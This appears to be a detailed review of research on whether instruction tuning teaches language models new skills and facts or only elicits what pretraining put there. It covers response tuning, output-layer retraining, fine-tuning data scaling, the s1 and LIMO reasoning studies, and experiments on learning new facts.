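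"Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning" tested how often a model gives an instruction's real answer a higher probability than a good answer to a different instruction. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after, and OLMo's rate did not change. The base models can therefore usually match an answer to its instruction before any tuning. They fail to produce that answer because other continuations, such as another question, are more probable.

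Even a model tuned only on poems or math problems usually answered unrelated requests sensibly, so tuning doesn't need to include examples of good general answers. The narrow training left only slight traces. For example, the math-tuned model tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training solutions did. The exception was chess, where the tuned models replied to nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is because chess games open in so few ways.

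To explain why such different kinds of training work, they wrote a correction by hand. For every possible next token, they multiplied the base model's probability by a weight from their rules and rescaled the results to sum to one:

new probability ∝ base probability × rule weight.

One rule slowly raises the chance of ending the answer as it gets longer. Another penalizes words that the answer has already used. The third changes the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. For instance, it lowers those of "I" and "We", which the base model often used to begin a mistaken refusal. The rules contain nothing about questions or answers, yet they raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing any one rule cut the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

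The standard in these tests was low, though, because each opponent was a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on LIMA, which is far from a strong assistant. Hewitt and colleagues printed three sample answers from the rule-based method and considered only one of them really good. The experiments show that basic instruction following takes very little to bring out, but they don't show how well the model then does the task.

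In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently tried response tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, two Gemma-2 models from Google and Mistral 7B v0.3. Human raters accepted 90% of the larger Gemma model's answers. Training with the paired questions still helped, mostly with following detailed requests. On a test that splits each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them after instruction tuning and 69% after response tuning.

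An and colleagues also mixed refusals into the answers, each explaining the safety rule behind it, but left out the harmful requests. The models refused harmful requests almost as often as models trained on requests and answers together. They had learned the policy from the refusals, and could apparently recognize before this training which requests it covered.

### Retraining only the output layer

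In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. A language model's earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and a final layer converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The final layer uses only the hidden state, so only the earlier layers can combine information from different parts of the text.

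Chen and colleagues froze all the earlier layers of a base model and trained an adjustment to the final one. They trained it by distillation, bringing the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of its tuned version. They counted any gains as superficial because the way the model processes the text had not changed. Each cell below gives the scores of the base model, the base model with the adjusted final layer, and the fully tuned model, in that order.

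| Model | Grade-school math solved (%) | Toxicity (0 is best) | Harmful responses (%) | True and informative answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7 / 14.0 / 23.0 | 0.77 / 0 / 0 | 66 / 0 / 0 | 34 / 66 / 68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6 / 22.6 / 32.4 | 0.85 / 0 / 0 | 80 / 0 / 0 | 23 / 55 / 71 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 22.4 / 27.7 / 44.0 | 0.86 / 0 / 0 | 92 / 12 / 6 | 33 / 64 / 75 |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8 / 67.0 / 72.3 | 0.81 / 0 / 0 | 29 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 65 / 74 |

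The new output layer recovered all of the gain on toxicity and all or nearly all on harmful requests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it recovered between two-thirds and nearly all of the gain. On GSM8K math problems, it recovered 53% and 62% of the gain for the Llama models, but 25% for Mistral and 38% for Qwen.

One GSM8K problem asks for the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The base model with the new output layer set out the work in the tuned model's style and got all three subtotals right ($204, $160 and $330), but added them up to $894. The tuned model gave the correct total, $694. In a token count like Lin and colleagues', that digit counts as one change among dozens of tokens, but it decides whether the answer is right. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tuned model is better at reasoning and combining information, and that this part of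 alignment is not superficial.

The conclusion depends on treating whatever the output layer can't recover as new. But a model can have a skill that a linear layer can't read from the final hidden state. The base model might do the addition correctly in another context, such as after some worked examples, because a prompt changes what the earlier layers compute. In Chen and colleagues' own results, URIAL raised Llama-2-13B's math score from 6.6% to 17.7% without changing any weights. Tuning the earlier layers could likewise direct the model towards a computation it had already learned. The part of the math gain that the output layer can't recover is therefore an upper limit on what post-training added, at least for these models and this training data.

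The test is also generous because the output layer is large. In Llama-2-7B it holds about 131 million numbers, one for each pairing of its 32,000 tokens with the 4,096 entries of the hidden state, so even a shallow change there could store a fair amount of information from the tuned model. Chen and colleagues found that some of what it stores is general. They trained a similar adjustment on the 7-billion-parameter Llama and attached it to the 13-billion-parameter one, which cut harmful responses from 80% to zero and raised the math score from 6.6% to 16.8%. The larger model can hardly have gained much arithmetic ability from a smaller one this way, so most of the rise in the math score probably came from laying out the working better.

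### Newer base models

Zhao and colleagues' comparison ends with models from 2024, and the evidence on later ones is more scattered. Base models still don't reliably follow a bare instruction. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows a base model that Mistral released in December 2025 treating an instruction as text to continue. To work around this, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives a base model worked examples before the questions. With a single example in the prompt, the base model wrote lists of 20 values that came close to the requested probability distribution on at least three of five tasks. Its tuned version also came close on at least three.

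*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) provides the clearest recent support for the hypothesis. It tests whether models keep track of where things are in a story. Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2 models' scores on open-ended questions by up to 52 percentage points. Tuning did not improve scores on an implicit test of the same skill, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. It helped the models express the skill when answering questions but did not improve the skill itself.

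*The Imitation Game* (2026) applies Lin and colleagues' token-shift analysis to models tuned on reasoning problems. After supervised fine-tuning, the shifted tokens include "algorithm", "sequence" and "grid" as well as greetings and disclaimers. The stylistic shifts that Lin and colleagues found thus reflect both the chat data of 2023 and the nature of tuning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports, however, that reinforcement learning on mathematics shifts fewer tokens than supervised tuning does.

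URIAL has not worked on every model family. Chen and colleagues could not get it to work on Qwen, which often ended its answer immediately. Yet *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compared sample outputs and found that Qwen3 base models broke tasks into orderly numbered lists, while Llama-3 base models tended to repeat themselves. Some newer base models may behave more like assistants before tuning because their pretraining text already contains instructions or other models' answers. To guard against this, Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally put instruction data into pretraining. Response tuning worked as well on it as on Llama-2-7B.

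## Does skill at hard tasks keep growing with more fine-tuning data?

In the LIMA experiments, more data did not visibly raise the grades, but the grades did not measure correctness. Raghavendra and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping earlier if a dataset ran out, and compared them with the untuned models. They avoided instruction-tuned models because developers had probably already trained those heavily on the same tasks.

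The four tasks were grade-school math (7,500 training examples from GSM8K), coding (10,000), instruction following (5,000 from the Conifer dataset and 15,000 from Dolly) and multi-hop questions (2,700), which require an intermediate answer. For example, a model asked which government post was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* first has to identify her as Shirley Temple.

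### A power law

Scores kept rising with more data, but each further example added less. Raghavendra and colleagues found that the scores follow a power law,

score ≈ a × D^(1/b),

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and a and b are constants that they estimated for each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so ten times the data multiplies the score by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. The fitted curve gives 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after all 7,500. Doubling a score takes about 200 times as many examples.

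The table shows how much ten times the data raises each score in relative terms, calculated from the published constants.

| Task | Llama-3-8B | Mistral 7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 35% | 59% | 52% |
| Multi-hop questions | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Coding | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| Instruction following (Conifer) | 21% | 28% | 26% |
| Instruction following (Dolly) | 12% | 16% | 17% |

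Llama-3-8B improves much more slowly at coding than at math. Its rate of improvement on the same test also differs between two instruction datasets, Conifer and Dolly. Conifer's prompts contain many explicit constraints, like the test's, while Dolly's are everyday questions. So the rate depends on both the skill and how closely the training data matches the test.

The formula can't hold outside the range that Raghavendra and colleagues tested. It gives a score of zero with no fine-tuning, whatever the base model can do, and a score above 100% for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K beyond about 280,000 examples. Each curve is also based on only a handful of dataset sizes, so other formulas with shrinking gains might fit about as well.

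These results contradict the claim that performance stops improving after a small set of examples, at least for math and multi-hop questions. Scores also depend heavily on the base model. On the fitted curves, Llama-3-8B scores 36% on GSM8K after 100 examples, while Llama-2-7B scores only 22% after all 7,500. On each task, the base model that started ahead stayed ahead as the data grew. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested Llama-3 on GSM1k, a private set of new problems in the same style, to check that it had not simply seen the GSM8K test questions in pretraining. The scores followed a similar trend.

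### Correct answers and preferred answers

Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples each, one on LIMA's data and the other on examples of the task itself. GPT-4o then chose between the two models' answers, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study. All the figures are percentages.

| | Math | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after LIMA data | 14.7 | 21 |
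| Correct after task data | 46.5 | 36 |
| Judge prefers LIMA-trained model | 84.4 | 20 |
| Judge prefers task-trained model | 0.24 | 57 |
| Judge prefers neither | 14.2 | 23 |

On math, the judge probably chose based on layout. GSM8K solutions are lists of sub-questions and calculations with a number at the end, so the answers of a model trained on them look terse next to those of a model trained on LIMA's full explanations. On multi-hop questions, though, the judge preferred the more accurate model.

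The accuracy gap is also imperfect evidence, because some of the 32 points could come from format. The task-trained model was trained to lay out its work in a way that suits GSM8K, and the LIMA-trained model was not. Under the hypothesis, post-training can teach format, so that part of the gap would not count against it.

### Format errors and reasoning errors

To separate format from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers that Llama-3 models gave before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. GPT-4o checked each wrong answer separately for each type of error. For math, these were errors in the required format, reasoning and arithmetic.

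Format errors fell sharply over the first 100 examples and then leveled off, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the data grew. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not supply all of a model's capabilities, because models can improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively" during post-training. The second possibility could still fit the hypothesis, since a model that learns to apply its reasoning better may have had the ability all along.

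The statistics behind the conclusion are also weaker than they look. For Llama-3-8B, reasoning errors correlate almost perfectly with total mistakes (r² of 0.98 on math and 0.99 on multi-hop questions), while format errors correlate less well (0.93 and 0.83). But GPT-4o examined only wrong answers, and a wrong answer to a math problem nearly always contains a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic. Reasoning errors and total mistakes would therefore rise and fall together no matter what caused the improvement. The leveling off of format errors is more informative.

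### Competition math from a thousand examples

In early 2025, two studies reported that fine-tuning on about a thousand examples was enough for models to solve much harder math. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them math problems, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed questions that either of two smaller models could solve, then chose 1,000 of the rest across 50 subjects, favoring those with longer reasoning. Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

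In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on 817 examples. They filtered tens of millions of problems down to ones that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve. They took solutions from official answers, human experts and models including DeepSeek R1, and kept those with clear steps and frequent checks of intermediate results.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 (an American high-school competition), MATH500 (competition problems of varying difficulty) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The two studies tested the starting model separately.

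| Model | Fine-tuning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, s1 tests | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with forced extra thinking | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Starting model, LIMO tests | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| OpenThoughts data | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 |
| NuminaMath data | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 |

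Ye and colleagues trained the last two models themselves, from the same starting point, to show what larger datasets achieve. Training on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions made the model worse. The abstract's claim that LIMO raised AIME accuracy from 6.5% to 57.1% uses this NuminaMath-trained model as its baseline. The starting model scored 16.5%, so LIMO's improvement over it is still very large.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The starting model's scores in the two studies differ by 10 points, or about three problems. Muennighoff and colleagues took one answer to each problem, always picking the most probable next token, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled answers. Gains of 30 or 40 points are too large to be an artifact of the small test or the sampling method, but smaller differences on this test mean little.

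The extra thinking in the third row came from an intervention called budget forcing. When s1 tried to stop reasoning, Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the token that ends the reasoning and added the word "Wait", so the model went on and often corrected itself. It solved two more AIME problems with no further training. *Continually self-improving AI* takes such gains as a sign that the ability was already latent. However, the model had already trained on 1,000 long reasoning examples before the extra thinking was added.

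### How much the selection matters

Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that the ability to reason "is already present in our model" after pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it". As evidence that more data adds little, they report that fine-tuning on all 59,000 examples gave an AIME score of 53.3%, one problem more than the 50.0% from the chosen 1,000. Their 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better with the larger set, so the experiment cannot rule out a sizable benefit from more data.

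A model fine-tuned on 1,000 random examples from the same pool scored 36.7%. Fine-tuning on all 59,000 gave a score almost 17 points higher, so more data did seem to help when the examples weren't carefully selected. Fine-tuning on an especially diverse 1,000 gave 26.7%, no better than the untuned model. It is a little surprising that the choice of examples mattered so much if fine-tuning only activated a skill the model already fully had, although activation may depend on choosing problems of the right difficulty.

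Ye and colleagues found that solution quality also mattered. They sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five quality levels, and the model trained on the best solutions beat the one trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME and 12 on MATH500. In another test, they had DeepSeek R1 write every solution to keep the style constant, and varied only the difficulty of the 500 problems. Harder training problems raised the AIME score by 16 points, to 51.5%. This implies that a model trained on easier problems scored about 35%, still twice the starting model's score. Much of the gain seems to come from R1's way of working through a problem rather than from the problems themselves.

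### The starting model and the source of the solutions

Neither study began with a base model. Muennighoff and colleagues call Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a pretrained model, but Alibaba had already post-trained it, and it solved about 80% of MATH500 before the experiment. Raghavendra and colleagues avoided this problem by using base models. The small datasets may have drawn out skills learned in earlier post-training, in which case the results are weaker evidence about pretraining.

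Ye and colleagues tried to show that pretraining was responsible by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. This model has the same size and architecture as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but it was trained on less math and code data, and the data was of lower quality. It reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, which is good evidence that the examples alone don't produce the skill. But both models had already been post-trained, so the comparison can't separate the effects of better pretraining from those of better post-training.

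*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tests how well models recover from a flawed line of reasoning, using a true base model, the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Base. Models trained on LIMO's examples, or on 600 others chosen by the same principle, were not necessarily worse at this than models trained on 8,000 or more. But their results varied greatly between checkpoints, and models with similar benchmark scores could differ markedly in how well they recovered. A small dataset can evidently produce a good score without making the underlying behavior stable.

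The source of the solutions is a more serious problem for the hypothesis. Gemini wrote all of s1's training solutions, and strong reasoning models wrote many of LIMO's. This is the likely exception to the pretraining ceiling that Li and Liu point to. Google and DeepSeek had used far more data and compute to make those models good reasoners, so even a small dataset of a thousand solutions contains some of the results of that long post-training.

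Two details suggest that s1 learned a way of working from the solutions. Only 53.6% of its training answers were correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. They also made a better model, s1.1, without a larger dataset by replacing Gemini's reasoning with DeepSeek R1's, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes.

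Whether this way of working counts as format or as a skill is largely a matter of definition. LIMO writes long solutions in which it marks its own statements as doubtful and recomputes them, which the starting model rarely does. A defender of the hypothesis can call this a style of answering that lets the model use the math it has already learned, while a critic can reply that checking one's own work is part of being good at math.

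### Harder problems and larger datasets

The evidence for steady gains from more data is stronger on the hardest problems. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) compares results on all of AIME 2024 with results on only the hardest AIME questions, where the score rose from 1.0% for the starting model to 35.4% after 2,000 examples and 52.1% after 10,000. It suggests that the starting model can already solve most ordinary problems, so a few well-chosen examples refine its existing skills, but it needs many more to build the skills for unfamiliar problems.

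The other half of the comparison, which covers AIME as a whole, is less reliable. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* compares a score of 56.7% with 1,000 examples to 53.3% with 59,000, but the 56.7% includes the gain from forced extra thinking. Under matching conditions, the 1,000-example model scored 50.0%. The experiment was too small to show whether more data raised or lowered the average score.

DeepSeek's results also suggest that 1,000 examples leave room for improvement. Muennighoff and colleagues report that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on 800,000 examples of R1's reasoning, compared with 56.7% for s1. They call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could do as well. The extra data may not explain the whole gap, because DeepSeek also used a different teacher.

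*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) extends the pattern to tasks that take many steps. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on sets of 316 to 100,000 examples of software tasks, then tested the models on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which require fixing real bugs, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks.

| Fine-tuning examples | SWE-bench Verified (100 problems) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
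|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 24.3% | not given |
| 31,600 | 26.3% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 | 39.7% | 10.9% |

The last tripling of the data multiplied the SWE-bench score by 1.5, a much faster rise than the GSM8K power law would give, and the score showed no sign of a plateau. Growth was uneven, though, since the tripling before it had added only two points. Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so this tests whether more examples keep helping rather than what a base model knows. The model still fails most of the tasks at these scores, and a thousand examples fall far short of the "sufficient" tuning that Zhou and colleagues described.

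### New skill or slow access to an old one?

A model's score could climb gradually because it is learning a skill from scratch or because each batch of examples makes a rare but correct approach slightly more likely. Raghavendra and colleagues scored the models' answers for accuracy, but did not check which problems the untuned models could solve given many attempts. The power law therefore shows how much data reliable performance takes, but not whether fine-tuning created the skill.

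Muennighoff and colleagues took up to 64 answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model s1 was fine-tuned from, and used the most common one, but the model still did not match s1. However, a majority vote can discard a correct answer that appears in only five of 64 attempts. To find out whether the model could already solve a problem, one would have to count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, and check that the success was not a lucky guess.

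In his Interconnects essay, Lambert takes the gains as evidence of elicitation. He compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a fixed chassis and engine and makes the car much faster by improving its aerodynamics. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between versions with most of the pretraining unchanged. He also discusses a math dataset with up to 14.3 million training examples. Scores improved up to that size, but most of the gain came early, and he argues that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can do far better than training on all those examples.

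Vergara-Browne and colleagues summarize both Lambert and Raghavendra's team as finding the hypothesis incomplete, and reply that its definition must include a target level of performance. Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong because post-training can change what a model does, not just how its answers look. A base model trained on math problems with reinforcement learning starts to write long chains of reasoning, and then scores higher on many other reasoning tests. Lambert thinks this can still be elicitation but is far from superficial. He thinks LIMO repeats LIMA's mistake of presenting small datasets as enough in themselves, and he is less critical of s1, which focuses on a method for getting more out of a model.

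Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. He thinks it safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pretraining. That is a reasonable default for model builders deciding where to spend effort, but it is not evidence about any particular skill. Raghavendra's practical view is similar. Summarizing more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, he writes that a little supervised fine-tuning gives a model the style of multi-step reasoning, even if the reasoning is often wrong. More examples help, but the gains are marginal relative to the cost of collecting the data. He also finds that reinforcement learning is more efficient after some supervised fine-tuning, because it can then improve accuracy instead of style.

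Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested this division of labor on a small base model, OLMo-2-1B. They fine-tuned it on 361 versions of GSM8K solutions that differed in how many solutions contained errors and of what kind, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Some runs used only eight training examples, each a single addition laid out correctly but with a wrong total, such as 655 + 115 = 26. The scores are the share of test problems the model solved at least once in two attempts.

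| Supervised training before reinforcement learning | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 35.0% |
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Only corrupted solutions (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight wrong sums | not given | 69.3% |

The eight wrong sums can't have taught the model arithmetic, but they showed it how to lay out an answer, and this nearly doubled what reinforcement learning achieved alone. The exact size of the gain is uncertain. Eight *correct* sums led to only 60.9%, and there is no obvious reason why wrong sums should teach the layout better, so the figures probably vary by several points from one run to the next.

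Models trained on corrupted solutions scored less than a third as high as models trained on correct ones, but reinforcement learning brought them to the same level. Accuracy before reinforcement learning had almost no correlation with accuracy afterwards. A low score after supervised fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a skill, since the same model may do well after a different kind of training.

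Misra and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning supplies the form and reinforcement learning discovers the reasoning. But their reinforcement learning gave the model about 320,000 attempts at thousands of math problems. With that much practice, the model could have learned new reasoning or become reliable at reasoning it had picked up in pretraining. The untuned model already solved 22% of the test problems on a single attempt.

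## Can fine-tuning teach facts that pretraining left out?

Facts make a cleaner test of the hypothesis than arithmetic. A model might work out a sum by reasoning, but it can only guess an obscure singer's record label unless it learned the name from its training text.

A model can answer a factual question wrongly for several reasons. It may lack the fact because the fact appeared rarely or never in the pretraining text. It may have stored the fact in a form that the question doesn't retrieve. Or it may rank the right answer above the wrong ones and still almost never produce it. Fine-tuning adds knowledge only in the first case, since in the other two it elicits a fact the model had already stored.

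### Training on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted facts from Wikidata, a public database, by whether Google's mid-sized base model PaLM 2-S already knew them. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. To sort the facts, they asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time collecting the most probable answer and 16 random samples. They used these 170 answers to place each fact in one of four categories.

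- Highly known (24% of the questions): the most probable answer was right with all ten sets of examples.
- Maybe known (23%): the most probable answer was right with some sets but not others.
- Weakly known (17%): the most probable answer was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- Unknown (36%): none of the 170 answers was right.

The training and test questions covered different facts, so the test measured how well the model used what it already knew. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its score on validation questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it could give most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it could give all the training answers, but it had become worse at answering questions about other facts. The table shows test accuracy in percent for models trained on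 a single category, at the peak and after 50 passes.

| Training facts | All test facts: peak | After 50 passes | Highly known test facts: peak | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Memorizing unknown facts cost the model about 40 points on facts it had previously known well. Across all the mixtures, the effect was close to linear:

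test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. The damage also spread to types of question that were not in the training data. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented most of it. The model then declined more than 40% of the test questions, but its accuracy on the rest stayed at 61.8% however long it trained.

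Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their facts in pretraining, as the hypothesis holds, but that fine-tuning teaches more than style. Training on maybe-known facts gave 69.9% accuracy on other maybe-known facts, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known ones. This gain still counts as elicitation, because the model had shown some knowledge of those facts before fine-tuning. The model eventually learned every unknown answer too, so the experiment doesn't rule out adding facts through fine-tuning, but adding them this way was slow and harmful.

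The harm now looks avoidable. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer models with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned about 95% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell from 93% to 78%. They then added a penalty for predictions that differed from those of a copy of the model saved early in fine-tuning. With the penalty, the model learned the new facts almost as well, and its accuracy on the known facts fell by only about 2 points.

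Kaplan and colleagues also explain the harm differently, as interference between similar names. The 2024 study suggested that the model may pick up a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. But when the new facts concerned random codes, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million of them. New facts about name-like entities did cause forgetting. For example, after learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. A general habit of guessing should have caused errors in both cases, so interference is the better explanation.

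In one of their experiments, they trained only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and the model learned the question-and-answer format but only 1% of the new facts. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, the model learned 94% of the facts. Whether fine-tuning adds facts thus depends partly on which parameters developers train.

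### News from after the cutoff

To test whether a model can use a new fact and not just repeat it, Raghavendra and colleagues built Facts100, a set of 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends. Each event has a direct question, such as which artist had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023 (Miley Cyrus), and a multi-hop question, such as who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

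They compared the base model with a version fine-tuned on older multi-hop questions. They introduced the events either by fine-tuning on the direct questions, where the response gave the event and the answer, or by putting the event in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Direct: base | Direct: post-trained | Multi-hop: base | Multi-hop: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
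| No new information | 8 | 32 | 12 | 27 |
| Fine-tuned on the events | 65 | 81 | 37 | 55 |
| Event in the prompt | 49 | 86 | 34 | 71 |

The scores on the direct questions after fine-tuning are weak evidence that the models learned usable facts, because the models had trained on those same questions. They had not trained on the multi-hop questions, where scores rose by 25 points for the base model and 28 for the post-trained model. Fine-tuning therefore taught both models some facts that they could use in a further reasoning step. This is evidence against the view that pretraining sets a ceiling on what a model can know.

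Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that post-training for reasoning makes a model better at taking in new facts. Their results support this for events given in the prompt, where the post-trained model gained 44 points on multi-hop questions, compared with 22 for the base model. When the models learned the events through fine-tuning, their gains were nearly equal, and the post-trained model finished ahead mainly because it had started ahead.

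The base model probably struggled partly with the format, since it missed half of the direct questions even with the event in the prompt. Tuning it first on LIMA's examples raised its multi-hop score with the event in the prompt from 34% to 48%. The post-trained model still scored 23 points higher, a gap that is harder to attribute to chat style. The post-trained model also answered 32% of the direct questions correctly before it was shown any of the events, which suggests that some answers were guessable or had appeared in the pretraining data.

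The method closest to pretraining, next-token training on only one statement of each event, was the least effective. After three passes, the base model answered 35% of direct questions and 16% of multi-hop questions correctly, and the multi-hop score was barely higher than before training.

### Facts that a question can't reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, explain why the wording matters. Nobody can say exactly what text a commercial model was trained on, so they trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives six facts in six sentences: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half, whose biographies were in the pretraining data but who did not appear in any of the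 fine-tuning questions.

With one biography per person, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, also failed. Accuracy was 96.6% with five biographies per person, reworded and with the sentences in different orders. Rewording without reordering gave 41%, and reordering the same sentences five times gave 70%.

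Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. In the model that had seen one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the earlier text, including details such as the birth date and university, which a question containing only the person's name doesn't supply. In the model trained on varied biographies, the classifier could predict all six facts almost perfectly right after the person's name.

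This result partly supports the hypothesis, because pretraining determined which facts fine-tuning could bring out. But a fact's presence in the weights was not enough for later training to make it usable, and Allen-Zhu and Li warn that fine-tuning is often too late to fix the problem. Mixing the questions about half of the people into pretraining worked much better, giving 86.6% accuracy on questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. This is a reason to include questions and answers in mid-training, and it makes the distinction between pretraining and post-training more important.

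Facts on the web usually appear in many wordings, so one might expect that the facts a model encodes but can't recall when asked are mostly rare ones. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found this pattern. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of the four questions asked for the relation in reverse.

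GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts tested but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Frontier models encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of popular facts was often more than 25 points higher. Models were worse at producing answers to reversed questions than to direct ones, but they could pick the right answer from a list equally well for both.

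The passage before a fact averages 116 words and may help a model infer the answer, although Calderon and colleagues screened out guessable facts and switched off reasoning for this test. Developers are also likely to favor Wikipedia in pretraining, so the 95–98% figure probably doesn't extend to facts from obscure web pages. Within these limits, the results fit the knowledge claim well. Most of the errors were on facts the models had already stored, and much of the remedy was a way of answering that developers now teach in post-training.

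### Answers that a model ranks first but doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models hold facts that even repeated sampling doesn't bring out. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones:

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs).

K depends on the method used to score answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it writes the answer, or that it outputs "True" when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden states. They call knowledge hidden when the internal score gives a higher K than every external score.

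"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. It sampled 1,000 answers per question and measured knowledge, K, by how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one. For every model and type of question, K was higher when the scores came from the model's hidden states than when they came from its output probabilities. The gap averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

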